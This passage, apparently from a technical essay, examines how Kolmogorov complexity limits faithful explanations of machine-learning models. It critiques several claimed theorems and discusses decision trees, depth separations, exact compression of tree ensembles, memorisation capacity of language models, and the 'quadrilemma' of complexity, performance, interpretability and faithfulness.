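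The last qualification matters because metric entropy measures a class, not its individual members. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* gives the example of a class that contains one function. Its entropy is zero however complicated the function is, because the decoder can have that function built in. Rao ignores this distinction in Theorem 3.4, where he states that for *every* L-Lipschitz function, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L × 2^(−k/d). A constant function is a counterexample, because a few bits are enough to explain it with no error.

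Rao's proof has two errors. He first assumes that a k-bit explanation divides the cube into at most 2^(k+1) regions and returns a single value in each. But a very short program can return the first input unchanged, which gives a different output for every value of that input. He then argues that one region must be large and that the model's output must vary a lot within it. But the Lipschitz condition only limits how much the output can vary, to at most L times the size of the region.

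Even if the theorem were true, it would not support Rao's conclusion that exponential growth with the number of inputs is unavoidable. Solving his formula for k gives about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows only in proportion to d. For ten inputs, with L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 33 bits, while (L/δ)^d is 10 billion. Exponential growth follows from the bumps instead, and only for the hardest functions in the class.

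### The shape of the curve

The *error-complexity curve* plots, for each k, the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can reach. It never rises as k grows, because a larger limit still allows all the shorter explanations. For the single-exception model, the curve is almost at zero from the start. For the hidden parity, it stays high and then drops sharply. For a random function, it falls smoothly, and more slowly as the error shrinks.

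Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that almost any other shape is possible too. They treat the permitted error as a set of acceptable strings around the explanation, and ask how quickly the required number of bits falls as the set grows. For any string, doubling the number of acceptable strings saves at most about one bit, which is the patching bound in another form. They prove that this is essentially the only restriction. If a curve satisfies it and never rises, it closely matches the curve of some string, and therefore of some yes-or-no model when the string's length is a power of two.

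In one example, the smallest possible error for a truth table of N bits falls gradually to one third as the explanation's length approaches about 0.08N bits. It then drops abruptly to one sixth and falls gradually again, reaching zero at about 0.73N bits. With twenty facts, the abrupt drop happens within a narrow range of lengths around 86,000 bits. An analyst who stopped just before it would have no warning that a slightly longer explanation could halve the error.

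The same paper contains an experiment in which the curve bends the other way. Vereshchagin and Vitányi took a simple picture of a cross, flipped pixels at random to make a noisy version, and looked for the best approximation to the noisy picture at each length. They used an ordinary compression program in place of K, which is uncomputable. The error fell steeply up to about 250 bits and much more slowly afterwards, reaching zero only at about 3,100 bits. At 250 bits, the best approximation to the noisy picture differed from the original clean one in just three pixels, and nearly all the remaining bits encoded noise. A short explanation can capture the pattern of a model that resembles the noisy cross and miss only the irregularities, but a model that resembles the hidden parity has no pattern that a shorter explanation could capture.

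Rao claims in his Theorem 3.5 that for Lipschitz models the curve eventually shows diminishing returns. Beyond some length k₀, each additional bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This is trivially true, because once k reaches K(f), the model can serve as its own explanation and the error is zero. One can therefore always choose k₀ = K(f), and the theorem then covers only lengths at which the error is already zero. Rao nevertheless presents it as support for the common practice of choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. His proof doesn't establish anything stronger. He assumes that the improvement per bit goes up infinitely often, and concludes that one can pick out a sequence of ever larger improvements. But the improvements could also go down in between, in which case such a sequence need not exist.

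The hidden parity can be turned into a counterexample to diminishing returns below K(f), with no need to leave Rao's class of models. Let each of d inputs be any number between 0 and 1, and define

f(x) = ½ − ½ × the product of (1 − 2xᵢ) over all i in S.

At the corners of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, this is the parity of S. Between the corners it changes smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant L of at most √d. The explanation "it always returns ½" has a worst-case error of exactly ½. If an explanation has a worst-case error below ½, rounding its output to 0 or 1 gives the correct parity at every corner, so for nearly every S such an explanation needs d bits, give or take a constant. The curve therefore stays at ½ until the explanation is almost as complex as the model, then drops to zero.

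With expected error, the curve can reach zero well before K(f), as it did for the bank that received applications only from individuals. Rao's Lemma 2.15, which rules this out, fails for another reason when the inputs are continuous. Suppose incomes are spread evenly over the real numbers from 0 to 100,000, and a model approves everyone except a person with one exact income, specified to a million random decimal places. Every range of incomes has a positive probability, but that exact income has probability zero. The explanation "It always approves" therefore has an expected error of zero, though it is over three million bits simpler than the model. In the proof, Rao infers that an explanation that agrees with the model with probability one agrees with it on every input, which follows only if every input has a positive probability.

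The patching bound has the same limitation, because it counts inputs without regard to how often they occur. If every input has a probability of at least p, m disagreements give an expected error of at least m × p. If some inputs never occur, p is zero and the bound gives no guarantee about expected error.

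## Does the limit depend on how simplicity is measured?

The limits so far apply when simplicity is measured by program length. But analysts usually write explanations as decision trees or rule lists rather than general computer programs, because a clerk can follow a tree or list by hand. The natural measure of size is then the number of leaves or rules.

The Complexity Gap Theorem also holds for measures such as decision tree size, since its proof only requires each function to have a single complexity. If the smallest decision tree that computes a model has 500 leaves, every tree with fewer leaves disagrees with the model on some input. But a model can be simple by one measure and very complex by another, since the smallest tree can be very large even when the shortest program is very short.

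### Parity and decision trees

Suppose the bank's network takes n yes-or-no facts and approves an applicant if an odd number of them are "yes". This is the parity function of all n facts. A very short program can compute it by counting the "yes" answers and checking whether the total is odd, because it has no secret subset to specify, unlike the hidden parity of the last section.

A decision tree asks about one fact at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a *leaf*, which gives the output. The tree's *depth* is the largest number of questions it asks about any applicant. Trees are bad at parity for the following reason:

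1. Take a leaf that applicants can reach without a question about some particular fact. Pair up the inputs that reach it, so that the two inputs in each pair differ only in that fact.
2. The two inputs in a pair have opposite parities, but the leaf gives them the same output. The leaf is therefore right on exactly half of the inputs that reach it.
3. In a tree of depth less than n, every leaf leaves out at least one fact. The whole tree is therefore right on exactly half of all inputs.
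4. An exact tree can't contain any such leaf. Each of its leaves comes after questions about all n facts, so only one input can reach it. Since there are 2^n inputs, the tree needs at least 2^n leaves.

*Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) points out that a complete tree asking about all n facts has 2^n leaves and can compute any function of them. Parity is therefore as hard for decision trees as any function. With 40 facts, an exact tree for parity has 1.1 trillion leaves, and a tree that asks about only 39 of the facts is right on half the inputs. A tree with a million leaves is right on at most 50.00005% of inputs, because a leaf does better than half only if it comes after all 40 questions, and each such leaf covers a single input.

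A function f with a large K(f) can't have a small exact tree, because any small tree can be turned into a short program. For 40 facts, about nine bits per leaf are enough to record the tree's shape, questions and outputs. If K(f) is a billion bits, an exact tree therefore needs at least about 110 million leaves. When no small exact tree exists, K(f) may be either large or small.

Rao overlooks this when he states that tree size approximates Kolmogorov complexity. In Proposition 3.7, he gives the complexity of a tree with |T| nodes as on the order of |T| log |T|, but his proof only describes a way to encode the tree, which gives an upper limit. For the parity of 40 facts, the formula gives about 90 trillion bits for a function that a one-line program can compute.

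The result also depends on which questions the tree can contain. In a *parity decision tree*, a single question can test the parity of any set of facts. Such a tree computes the parity of all 40 facts with one question and two leaves.

### Three cases for approximation by trees

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, include the choice of questions in their definitions. They fix a yes-or-no model c and a class H of permitted questions, and consider trees built only from questions in H. The model is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε above zero, some finite tree has an expected error of at most ε. It is *interpretable* if a single function of ε bounds the required tree depth for every distribution once ε is below a threshold, which may depend on the distribution. It is *uniformly interpretable* if the bound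 holds for every ε and every distribution.

One might expect many gradations between these definitions, with the depth growing slowly for some models and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three possibilities if H has a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs that questions from H can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. The cases are:

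1. The model is not approximable.
2. The model is approximable but not interpretable.
3. The model is uniformly interpretable, and a single depth is enough for every distribution and every permitted error.

They illustrate all three cases with a disk. Suppose each applicant is a point in a plane, and the model approves exactly the points inside a circle of radius 1. An example of case 1 is a tree that can only ask which side of a vertical line a point is on. It can't distinguish the centre of the disk from a point directly above the disk, so if half of the applicants are at each of these points, every such tree misclassifies half of them. An example of case 2 is a tree that can use lines at any angle. It can approximate the disk for any distribution of applicants, but the required depth grows without limit as the applicants are concentrated closer to the circle.

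The disk moves to case 3 if no applicant falls in a ring just outside the circle. The outline of a polygon then fits inside the ring, and a tree can check an applicant's point against each side in turn. If the ring is 0.1 wide, a regular octagon fits, so the tree needs at most eight questions to classify every applicant correctly.

A single depth is enough for every model in case 3, including those that no tree matches exactly. The proof starts from the weak condition that, for some depth d and every distribution, a tree of depth d beats a coin toss by at least a fixed margin.

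1. Take any finite sample of inputs. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a weighted mixture of depth-d trees in which, for every input in the sample, trees with more than half of the total weight give the right answer, again by a fixed margin.
2. Because the VC dimension is finite, a fixed number r of trees drawn from this mixture can get every input right by majority vote, however large the sample is.
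3. Joining the r trees end to end and recording the majority at each final leaf gives one tree of depth at most r × d. It is exact on the sample.
4. A large enough sample represents the whole distribution to within ε for all trees of that depth at once, so the same tree has an expected error of at most ε. Reducing ε requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree.

If the weak condition fails, Bressan and colleagues can take any proposed limit on depth and construct a distribution that breaks it. The model is then in case 1 or case 2.

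In case 3 the depth is fixed, but the tree may have to change with ε. In one of their examples, the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, the model singles out 0, and the only permitted questions are whether a number lies between 1 and some n. One question is enough for any ε above zero, if n is large enough. But no tree is exact, because every finite tree gives 0 the same output as all sufficiently large numbers. This can't happen with program length, because only finitely many programs fit within any given length. Depth counts the question but not the bits needed to write n, which increase as ε shrinks.

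Bressan and colleagues extend the result to other measures of size, including the number of gates in a circuit built from the permitted questions. They show that if H has infinite VC dimension, the depth in case 3 grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), but they leave open whether it has to grow.

A function can be "uniformly interpretable" even if no person could understand its tree. If there are 40 yes-or-no facts and each question is about one of them, a complete tree of depth 40 is always exact, so every function is in case 3, including parity and functions chosen by coin toss. The size of the constant is what matters in practice, and the three cases put no limit on it.

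### Deep and shallow networks

Neural networks show a similar dependence on form. The *tent function* takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most ½, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Its graph rises from 0 to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the function to its own output gives a graph with two peaks, applying it a third time gives four, and thirty applications in total give about 537 million.

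A *ReLU* unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two of these units can compute the tent function, so a network of thirty layers with two units each can compute all thirty applications. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend to the graph. The graph has about 1.07 billion straight pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs about a billion units to compute the function exactly, instead of sixty.

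Allowing some error helps very little. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) counts how often each function crosses ½. If one function crosses far more often than another, the one with fewer crossings must stay on one side of ½ through most of the other's crossings, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. By his count, a network with a single hidden layer of a million units is on the wrong side throughout more than 49% of the intervals between the crossings of the thirtyfold tent.

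His main theorem covers networks with more layers. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and no 20-layer network with a million units can match it that closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version in which the deep network needs on the order of k² layers and the shallower network's average error is at least 1/32.

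Telgarsky proves an even larger gap for *boosted trees*, a popular type of model that computes a weighted sum of decision trees. For k = 4, the deep network has only 204 units, but any sum of trees with up to 2^64 nodes in total (about 18 billion billion) differs from the network by at least 1/64 on average. An analyst who tried to explain this network with boosted trees could conclude that it was extremely complicated, even though "apply the tent function over and over" describes it almost completely.

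These are existence results about specially constructed functions. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) credits Eldan and Shamir with an earlier one, which shows that some functions need exponentially many units with one hidden layer but far fewer with two. None of these results shows that training produces such functions.

### Exact explanations smaller than the model

A model can also look more complicated than it is because its designers stored it inefficiently. Many banks use *random forests*, which consist of several decision trees that vote on each applicant. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer present an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that agrees with a forest on every possible input. They trained forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six standard data sets. The table gives averages over ten runs.

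| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an exact single tree |
|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| FICO | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 |
| Breast-Cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 |

On HTRU2, a single tree with 12 leaves always gives the same answer as a forest of ten trees with 43 leaves in total. This doesn't contradict the Complexity Gap Theorem, because the two compute the same function and so have the same K.

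The exact tree is smaller than the forest on only three of the six data sets, and on average it has more than four times as many leaves, although Vidal and colleagues describe their trees as "typically simpler". A forest stores its ten trees separately, while a single tree may need a separate leaf for many combinations of their votes. The algorithm proves that no smaller tree can match the forest, so any single tree with fewer leaves than the last column shows must disagree with the forest somewhere. Nobody can compute such a limit for K in general, but it can be computed for trees, though slowly. The average run on Breast-Cancer took 23 minutes, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

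Vidal and colleagues also tried removing every split that had no training examples on one side. For trees with the smallest possible depth, this cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 32.8 and hardly changed accuracy on new data (80.3% instead of 80.4%). But the pruned trees may disagree with the forest on people unlike anyone in the training data, so they are no longer completely faithful.

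Redundancy is more common in boosted trees. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes whole trees from a boosted model and reweights the rest. After each attempt, an optimisation program searches all possible inputs for one on which the old and new models disagree. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that input to its list of cases to match and tries again. If there is none, the smaller model matches the original on every input. This method reduced models with 50 components to 9 on the HTRU2 data set and 35 on House-16H.

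Programmers can do the same for some neural networks. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) presents a method for removing or merging units, and sometimes whole layers, without changing the function the network computes. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network for a certain type of network with a single hidden layer.

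### Short programs that nobody can follow

A short program can be useless to a person as an explanation. For example, SHA-256, a standard *hash function*, turns any file into 256 bits that look random. Its code fits on a page and mixes the input through 64 rounds of simple arithmetic. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict any of these bits without running the code.

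Suppose a bank's model writes out the application as text, applies SHA-256 and approves the applicant if the first bit of the result is 1. A page of code that does this is a completely faithful explanation of the model. A clerk could carry it out by hand, though it would take over 2,000 operations on 32-bit numbers for a short application. But the clerk couldn't say which facts count in an applicant's favour, or what a refused applicant should change, except by trying one change after another. Rao's suggestion that K corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function can't be right for this model.

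Like the hash rule, parity has a short program, and its output is just as sensitive, since changing any single fact reverses the decision. But general questions about parity are easy to answer. Exactly half of all possible inputs lead to approval, and a refused applicant can get approved by changing any one fact. The hash rule takes more bits to write down than parity, but that isn't what makes it harder to understand. A random table of the same length as the SHA-256 code would be no easier to summarise.

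### Limits on running time

One possible fix is to count only programs that finish quickly. The *time-limited complexity* K^t(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) within t steps for every input x. It is never less than K(f), and it never rises as t increases. The proof of the Complexity Gap Theorem also works for K^t, so an explanation that runs within t steps and is shorter than K^t(f) must disagree with f on some input.

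Chess endgames show how much a time limit can matter. A program a few pages long can determine by exhaustive search whether any position with seven pieces is won, lost or drawn, but it is far too slow to use during a game. Chess programmers have therefore run the search in advance and stored the results in tables that take up more than ten terabytes. K is tiny for this function, but the only known programs that always give the right answer almost instantly are enormous. Nobody has proved that a short, fast one doesn't exist.

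A time limit t set for computers doesn't rule out the page of SHA-256 code, because a computer runs it in about a millionth of a second. If t is instead the number of steps a clerk can manage in a few minutes, the code no longer qualifies. A limit on tree depth is of this kind, because depth is the number of comparisons needed to classify one input, as Vidal and colleagues note. The exact tree for the parity of 40 facts has over a trillion leaves, but a clerk who had it on a computer would answer only 40 questions per applicant. Depth therefore measures the work of following one decision, while the number of leaves is closer to measuring the work of reading the whole explanation.

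### What the reader already knows

An explanation can also be shorter for a reader who knows more. The *conditional complexity* K(f | z) is the length of the shortest program that computes f when given a text z, without counting the length of z. If z is the list of London postcodes, a very short program can compute the postcode model from earlier. If f is this year's model and z is last year's, and they differ only in their cut-off, K(f | z) may be a few dozen bits even though each model takes billions of bits to describe on its own.

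The Complexity Gap Theorem still applies if the analyst measures the complexity of both the model and the explanation given the same z. Comparing K(g | z) with K(f) would repeat the mistake in the postcode example.

Background knowledge can only help so much. One way to describe f is to write out z and then add the shortest program that computes f from it, so apart from a small overhead,

K(f) ≤ K(z) + K(f | z).

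If K(f) is ten billion bits and everything relevant that the reader knows fits into one billion, an exact explanation still needs about nine billion bits. The hard part is deciding what to include in z, the reader's background knowledge. An engineer can have last year's weight file on a laptop without being familiar with that model, but the formula treats the file as something the engineer knows.

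Günther and colleagues' test for an informative explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Under a weaker test, they call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one function that fits the output the reader has already seen. Rao mentions that Jung and Nardelli score an explanation by how much it reduces a user's surprise at the model's predictions, given what that user already knows. These two approaches measure how much a particular explanation adds to the reader's knowledge, while conditional complexity measures how much an exact explanation has to add.

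### Claims about human understanding

People understand parity perfectly well even though no small decision tree computes it, so the lack of a small matching tree doesn't show that nobody can understand a model exactly. A large K(f | z), where z contains everything the reader knows, is much better evidence because it rules out short exact explanations in every language the reader can use, including languages nobody has invented yet. The argument still assumes that people can't absorb very long explanations, but that is hard to dispute when the explanations are billions of bits long.

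A small K(f | z) is poor evidence for the opposite claim, that people *can* understand a model, because of cases like SHA-256. A small exact tree is better evidence if the reader can answer each of its questions. A tree with two leaves is useless if its only question is "Is the first bit of the hash 1?" But if the questions are about income and debts, a clerk with a 12-leaf tree can predict every decision and see what a refused applicant would have to change. We would need experiments with readers to find out whether the same clerk could cope with 40 leaves, or 200.

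## Are capable neural networks too complex to explain in full?

A short explanation must disagree with a model only if K(f) is large, and a network with billions of weights can still compute a trivial function. The practical importance of this limit on explanations therefore depends on how large K(f) is for the networks people train. Nobody can calculate K(f), but the length of any program that reproduces a network's outputs exactly gives an upper bound, and memorised data give a lower bound under some conditions.

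### Compressing the weights

The most obvious program for a network is its weight file plus the code that runs it. Many language models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven for the remaining digits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 128 billion bits in this format. The exponents waste much of this space. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in recent models, and that each 8-bit exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. *ZipServ* (2026) found nearly the same in Llama-3-8B and other models. Lossless compression can therefore reach about 10.6 bits per weight, or 85 billion bits for 8 billion weights.

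*LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers from a standard bell curve, rounded to BF16, carry 10.46 bits each, so trained weights taken one at a time are about as hard to compress as random ones. But K(f) could still be far below 85 billion bits, because this kind of compression only uses how often each value occurs. It can't much shrink the output of a *pseudorandom generator*, a short program that can produce billions of random-looking numbers. An untrained network's weights usually come from such a generator. As *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out, specifying an untrained network takes only its architecture and a random seed, the number that starts the generator.

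Engineers also shrink networks by *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), the best methods use 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss of performance. At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 32 billion bits. Rounding changes some of the outputs, so this figure is an upper limit on the complexity of the rounded network, not of the original. The rounded network is in effect a surrogate for the original, and is still far too long to read.

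### The training recipe as a description

Training is also a program. It starts from a random seed and adjusts the weights by fixed rules as it reads the data, so the code, the data and the seed together determine every weight. (On some hardware, the order of additions varies from run to run, which changes the rounding, so an exact recipe must fix or record that order.) K(f) is therefore at most the combined length of the code, the data and the seed.

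For a language model, this limit is worse than the one from the weight file. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That text takes up about 7 terabytes, or 56 trillion bits. It would have to shrink by a factor of more than 650 before the recipe became shorter than the compressed weights.

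DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so the rules of the game and the learning code generate all its training data. An exact recipe for its tens of millions of weights might take only a few hundred thousand bits. Measured by K, the weights contain hardly any information beyond the rules, the code and the seed. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which calls the source of the information in AlphaZero's weights "surprisingly tricky" to identify, shows that an observer with limited computing power can find much more structure in data than the program that generated them contains. The chess endgame tables in the last section are another example.

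AlphaZero's training recipe is a completely faithful explanation of the network, because anyone with enough computers could rerun the training and find out what the network would do in any position. But a player couldn't learn from the recipe why the network chooses one move over another. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) build *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* on this contrast. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their architectures, learning rules and objectives, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

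Lillicrap and Kording explain the contrast by arguing that most of the information in a working network comes from the world, which is complicated and arguably can't be compressed. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. A short program is unlikely to derive such facts. Their other main example is Go. They say that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but that any small set of rules for Go leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

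The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so Go doesn't support the claim about compression in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody knows a compact way to express the *instantaneous* valuation of a position, which is a claim about programs that are both short and fast. A Go network trained by self-play can have a small K(f) even if every explanation a player could use is very long. For a network that recognises objects, K(f) may well be large, because the recipe for training it includes all the photographs.

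#### How much a network takes in from its data

*Prequential coding* is a way to estimate how much information a network has absorbed during training. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses the first batch of data using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it. They repeat this with each new batch. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Suppose the messages total 1,000 billion bits, and the trained network could compress the same data to 990 billion. The difference, 10 billion bits, is the estimate of how much information the network contains.

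*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* uses this method and finds that the information in a model grows less than proportionally with its training data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the difference is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights. That length is measured against the range of weights the training algorithm might have produced from the same inputs, so the length isn't K.

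*Requential Coding* calls the estimate non-rigorous because nobody can decode the network from those 10 billion bits alone. The estimate can also fall below the network's true complexity, because the 990 billion bits subtracted to get it are only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the data given the network.

### Networks that have memorised random data

For a lower limit on K(f), suppose a network has trained on a record of N coin tosses, and its predictions make it possible to compress the record to R bits. A program for f and those R bits are then enough to reproduce the whole record, so

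K(record) ≤ K(f) + R + overhead.

By the earlier counting argument, fewer than one record in 500,000 has a description at least twenty bits shorter than itself. K(f) is therefore almost certainly at least N − R, the number of bits the network has memorised, minus the overhead and twenty bits.

Morris and colleagues measured N − R for small language models built like GPT-2. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights for a million steps each, varying the number of sequences. The memorised total rose with the amount of data until it reached a plateau roughly proportional to the number of weights. With weights stored in 16 bits (BF16), the plateau averaged 3.51 bits per weight, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94 across models. Storing each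 weight in 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower limits on capacity, since training may not find the best possible weights.

Other experiments have given lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight for models that had seen each piece of knowledge 1,000 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits didn't reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and estimated only 0.78 bits per weight. The figure evidently depends on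 the type of network, how it trains and what it stores, but in all these experiments capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

The lower limit may not hold for these particular networks, because Morris and colleagues used random seeds to control both the sampling of the data and the starting weights. A program containing their code and a seed could regenerate the data, repeat the training and arrive at the same network. K(f) for the model with 6.86 million weights may therefore be a few hundred thousand bits instead of 25 million. The lower limit would apply if the data had come from real coin tosses or physical noise, even though the resulting network would look the same.

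Networks trained on real text are harder to assess. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web pages, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead as the amount of data grew. These patterns also take up bits, but nobody has measured their Kolmogorov complexity. Models may also use less than their full capacity. In the experiments on random data, a model trained on 4 million sequences went through them about 500 times, whereas a large language model goes through most of its training text far fewer times. *Requential Coding* says that modern models typically finish training far short of their capacity.

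### A language model and a book

We can compare a model with 8 billion weights to a book of 100,000 words. The book has 560,000 characters, including a space after each word, and takes up 3.9 million bits at Suzuki and Wang's averages of 4.6 characters per word and 7 bits per plain English character. Its text has a much shorter description because English is predictable, but how much shorter is uncertain. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the number of bits language models need per character keeps falling as they process more of the preceding text. The uncompressed length is the right one for this comparison, since it is the most that a book of this size could hold.

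| Basis | Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file in BF16 | 16 | 128 billion | 33,000 |
| Lossless compression | 10.6 | 85 billion | 22,000 |
| Capacity for random sequences | 3.6 | 29 billion | 7,300 |
| Capacity for invented facts | 2 | 16 billion | 4,100 |
| Capacity for random labels | 0.78 | 6.2 billion | 1,600 |

The file sizes are upper limits on K(f). The capacities show how much a model of this size might hold if it had memorised random data. They assume that the capacities Morris and colleagues measured, in models at least 400 times smaller, scale up to this size.

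A book could describe the model completely only if K(f) were less than about one bit for every 2,000 weights. That seems very unlikely for a model that can reproduce many facts. Specifying a birth date within a given century takes about 15 bits, so a model that could reproduce the birth dates of a million people would contain 15 million bits, or about four books' worth, that no known short program can derive.

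A reader who already knows the birth dates wouldn't need the book to list them. Earlier we saw that the interpretation program for plain English might be billions of bits long, which would weaken any such comparison. This problem disappears for coin tosses made after the interpretation program was fixed, because nothing in the program can help to describe them. If the 6.86-million-weight model had memorised 25.1 million real coin tosses, a complete explanation would almost certainly need more than six books, no matter how well-read the reader was.

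### Why nobody can prove that a particular network is complex

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that there is a limit to how much complexity a mathematical proof can establish for any particular object. For networks, the argument goes like this:

1. Choose a set of axioms, such as those of standard set theory, and assume that they prove only true statements. Write a program that generates every proof from these axioms, one after another.
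2. Make the program stop at the first proof that some particular network has a K(f) of more than a billion bits. It then runs that network on whatever input it receives.
3. This program needs the axioms, the proof generator, the code for running networks and the number one billion. Suppose that all of this takes a million bits.
4. If the program ever found such a proof, it would itself be a million-bit program for the network's function. K(f) would then be at most a million, and the proof would have established something false. So there is no such proof.

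The same argument works for any threshold above about a million bits. Stronger axioms raise the threshold by at most about the number of bits it takes to state them. One could add "this network has K(f) above a billion bits" as an axiom, but the axiom would have to include the network.

We can still be almost certain that a network is complex if we know that its training data came from coin tosses. But the weight file doesn't record where the data came from, so someone who had only the file couldn't rule out that a pseudorandom generator had produced the data.

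### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang argue that if a task's right answers are complicated and an AI system reliably gives them, the system must be complicated too. They call the resulting conflict between complexity, performance, interpretability and faithfulness a *quadrilemma*.

Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system returns output y for input x. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by the *log perplexity*, −log₂ Q(y|x), where y is the right output. It is 0 if the system is certain of the right output, 1 bit if it gives it a probability of 50%, and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. If e is a completely faithful explanation of the system's probabilities for input x and, as before, has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

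−log₂ Q(y|x) + L × |e| + 2 log₂(L × |e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c.

C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. The inequality also holds on average over any distribution of inputs and correct outputs.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the right output:

1. List all possible outputs in a fixed order and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to the system's probabilities.
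2. To encode y, write down enough binary digits to pick out a small interval inside its segment. This takes at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 digits. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs at most 14.
3. A decoder that has the explanation can compute the segments, find the one that contains the interval and print y.
4. The decoder, the explanation and the digits together form a program that prints y when given x, so they can't be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends.

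The decoder that Suzuki and Wang write out can get stuck on a system that always gives the same answer to the same question. For each output in turn, it increases the precision until the output's probability is large enough to register, which never happens if the probability is zero. This is easy to fix without affecting the theorem, because the decoder can work out the encoder's precision from the number of digits in the code and skip any output that hasn't registered at that precision.

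### A million yes-or-no answers

C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can always contain the output and print it. If y is "yes" or "no", C(y|x) is only a few bits, which is less than the constant c, so the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. For a one-page reply, it can require at most about a page of explanation. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, because these must be at least as long as any explanation for a single input, up to a constant. But if every reply fits on one page, the extended result still requires no more than about a page of explanation.

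The inequality becomes much stronger if we treat many inputs as one. Let X be a list of a million loan applicants and Y the list of right answers. A single explanation must then cover the whole list, and the log perplexities of the answers add up. Suppose somebody tossed a coin for each applicant to decide the right answer, and the system has learned the results. For each applicant, it gives one answer a probability of 99%, and that answer is right for 99% of applicants.

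- C(Y|X) is almost certainly about 1,000,000 bits.
- The log perplexity averages 0.081 bits per applicant, or about 81,000 bits in total.
- The explanation therefore needs at least about 919,000 bits, less the constant c. That is 131,000 plain English characters, or 23,000 words.

A system that returned 50% for everyone would have a total log perplexity of 1,000,000 bits, and the inequality would allow a one-line explanation. The inequality would also allow a short explanation if the right answers followed five simple rules, because C(Y|X) would then be small.

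### Noise in the environment

Now suppose the right answer is whether the applicant will repay, and repayment is as unpredictable as a coin toss. C(Y|X) is again about 1,000,000 bits, so the environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. No system can predict repayment better than chance, so the best possible system returns 50% for everyone, and "it always returns 50%" is a short, completely faithful explanation of it. The inequality still holds, because the log perplexity is also a million bits. But the quadrilemma as stated in words fails if "good performance" means close to the best possible.

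Suzuki and Wang discuss part of this problem. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) measures how unpredictable the right output is, on average, for someone who knows the input and the true probabilities. No system can have an average log perplexity below it. They point out that if H(Y|X) replaces the average C(Y|X) in their inequality, the log perplexity alone satisfies it, and the explanation can be any length. The quadrilemma therefore limits explanations only to the extent that the average C(Y|X) exceeds the entropy.

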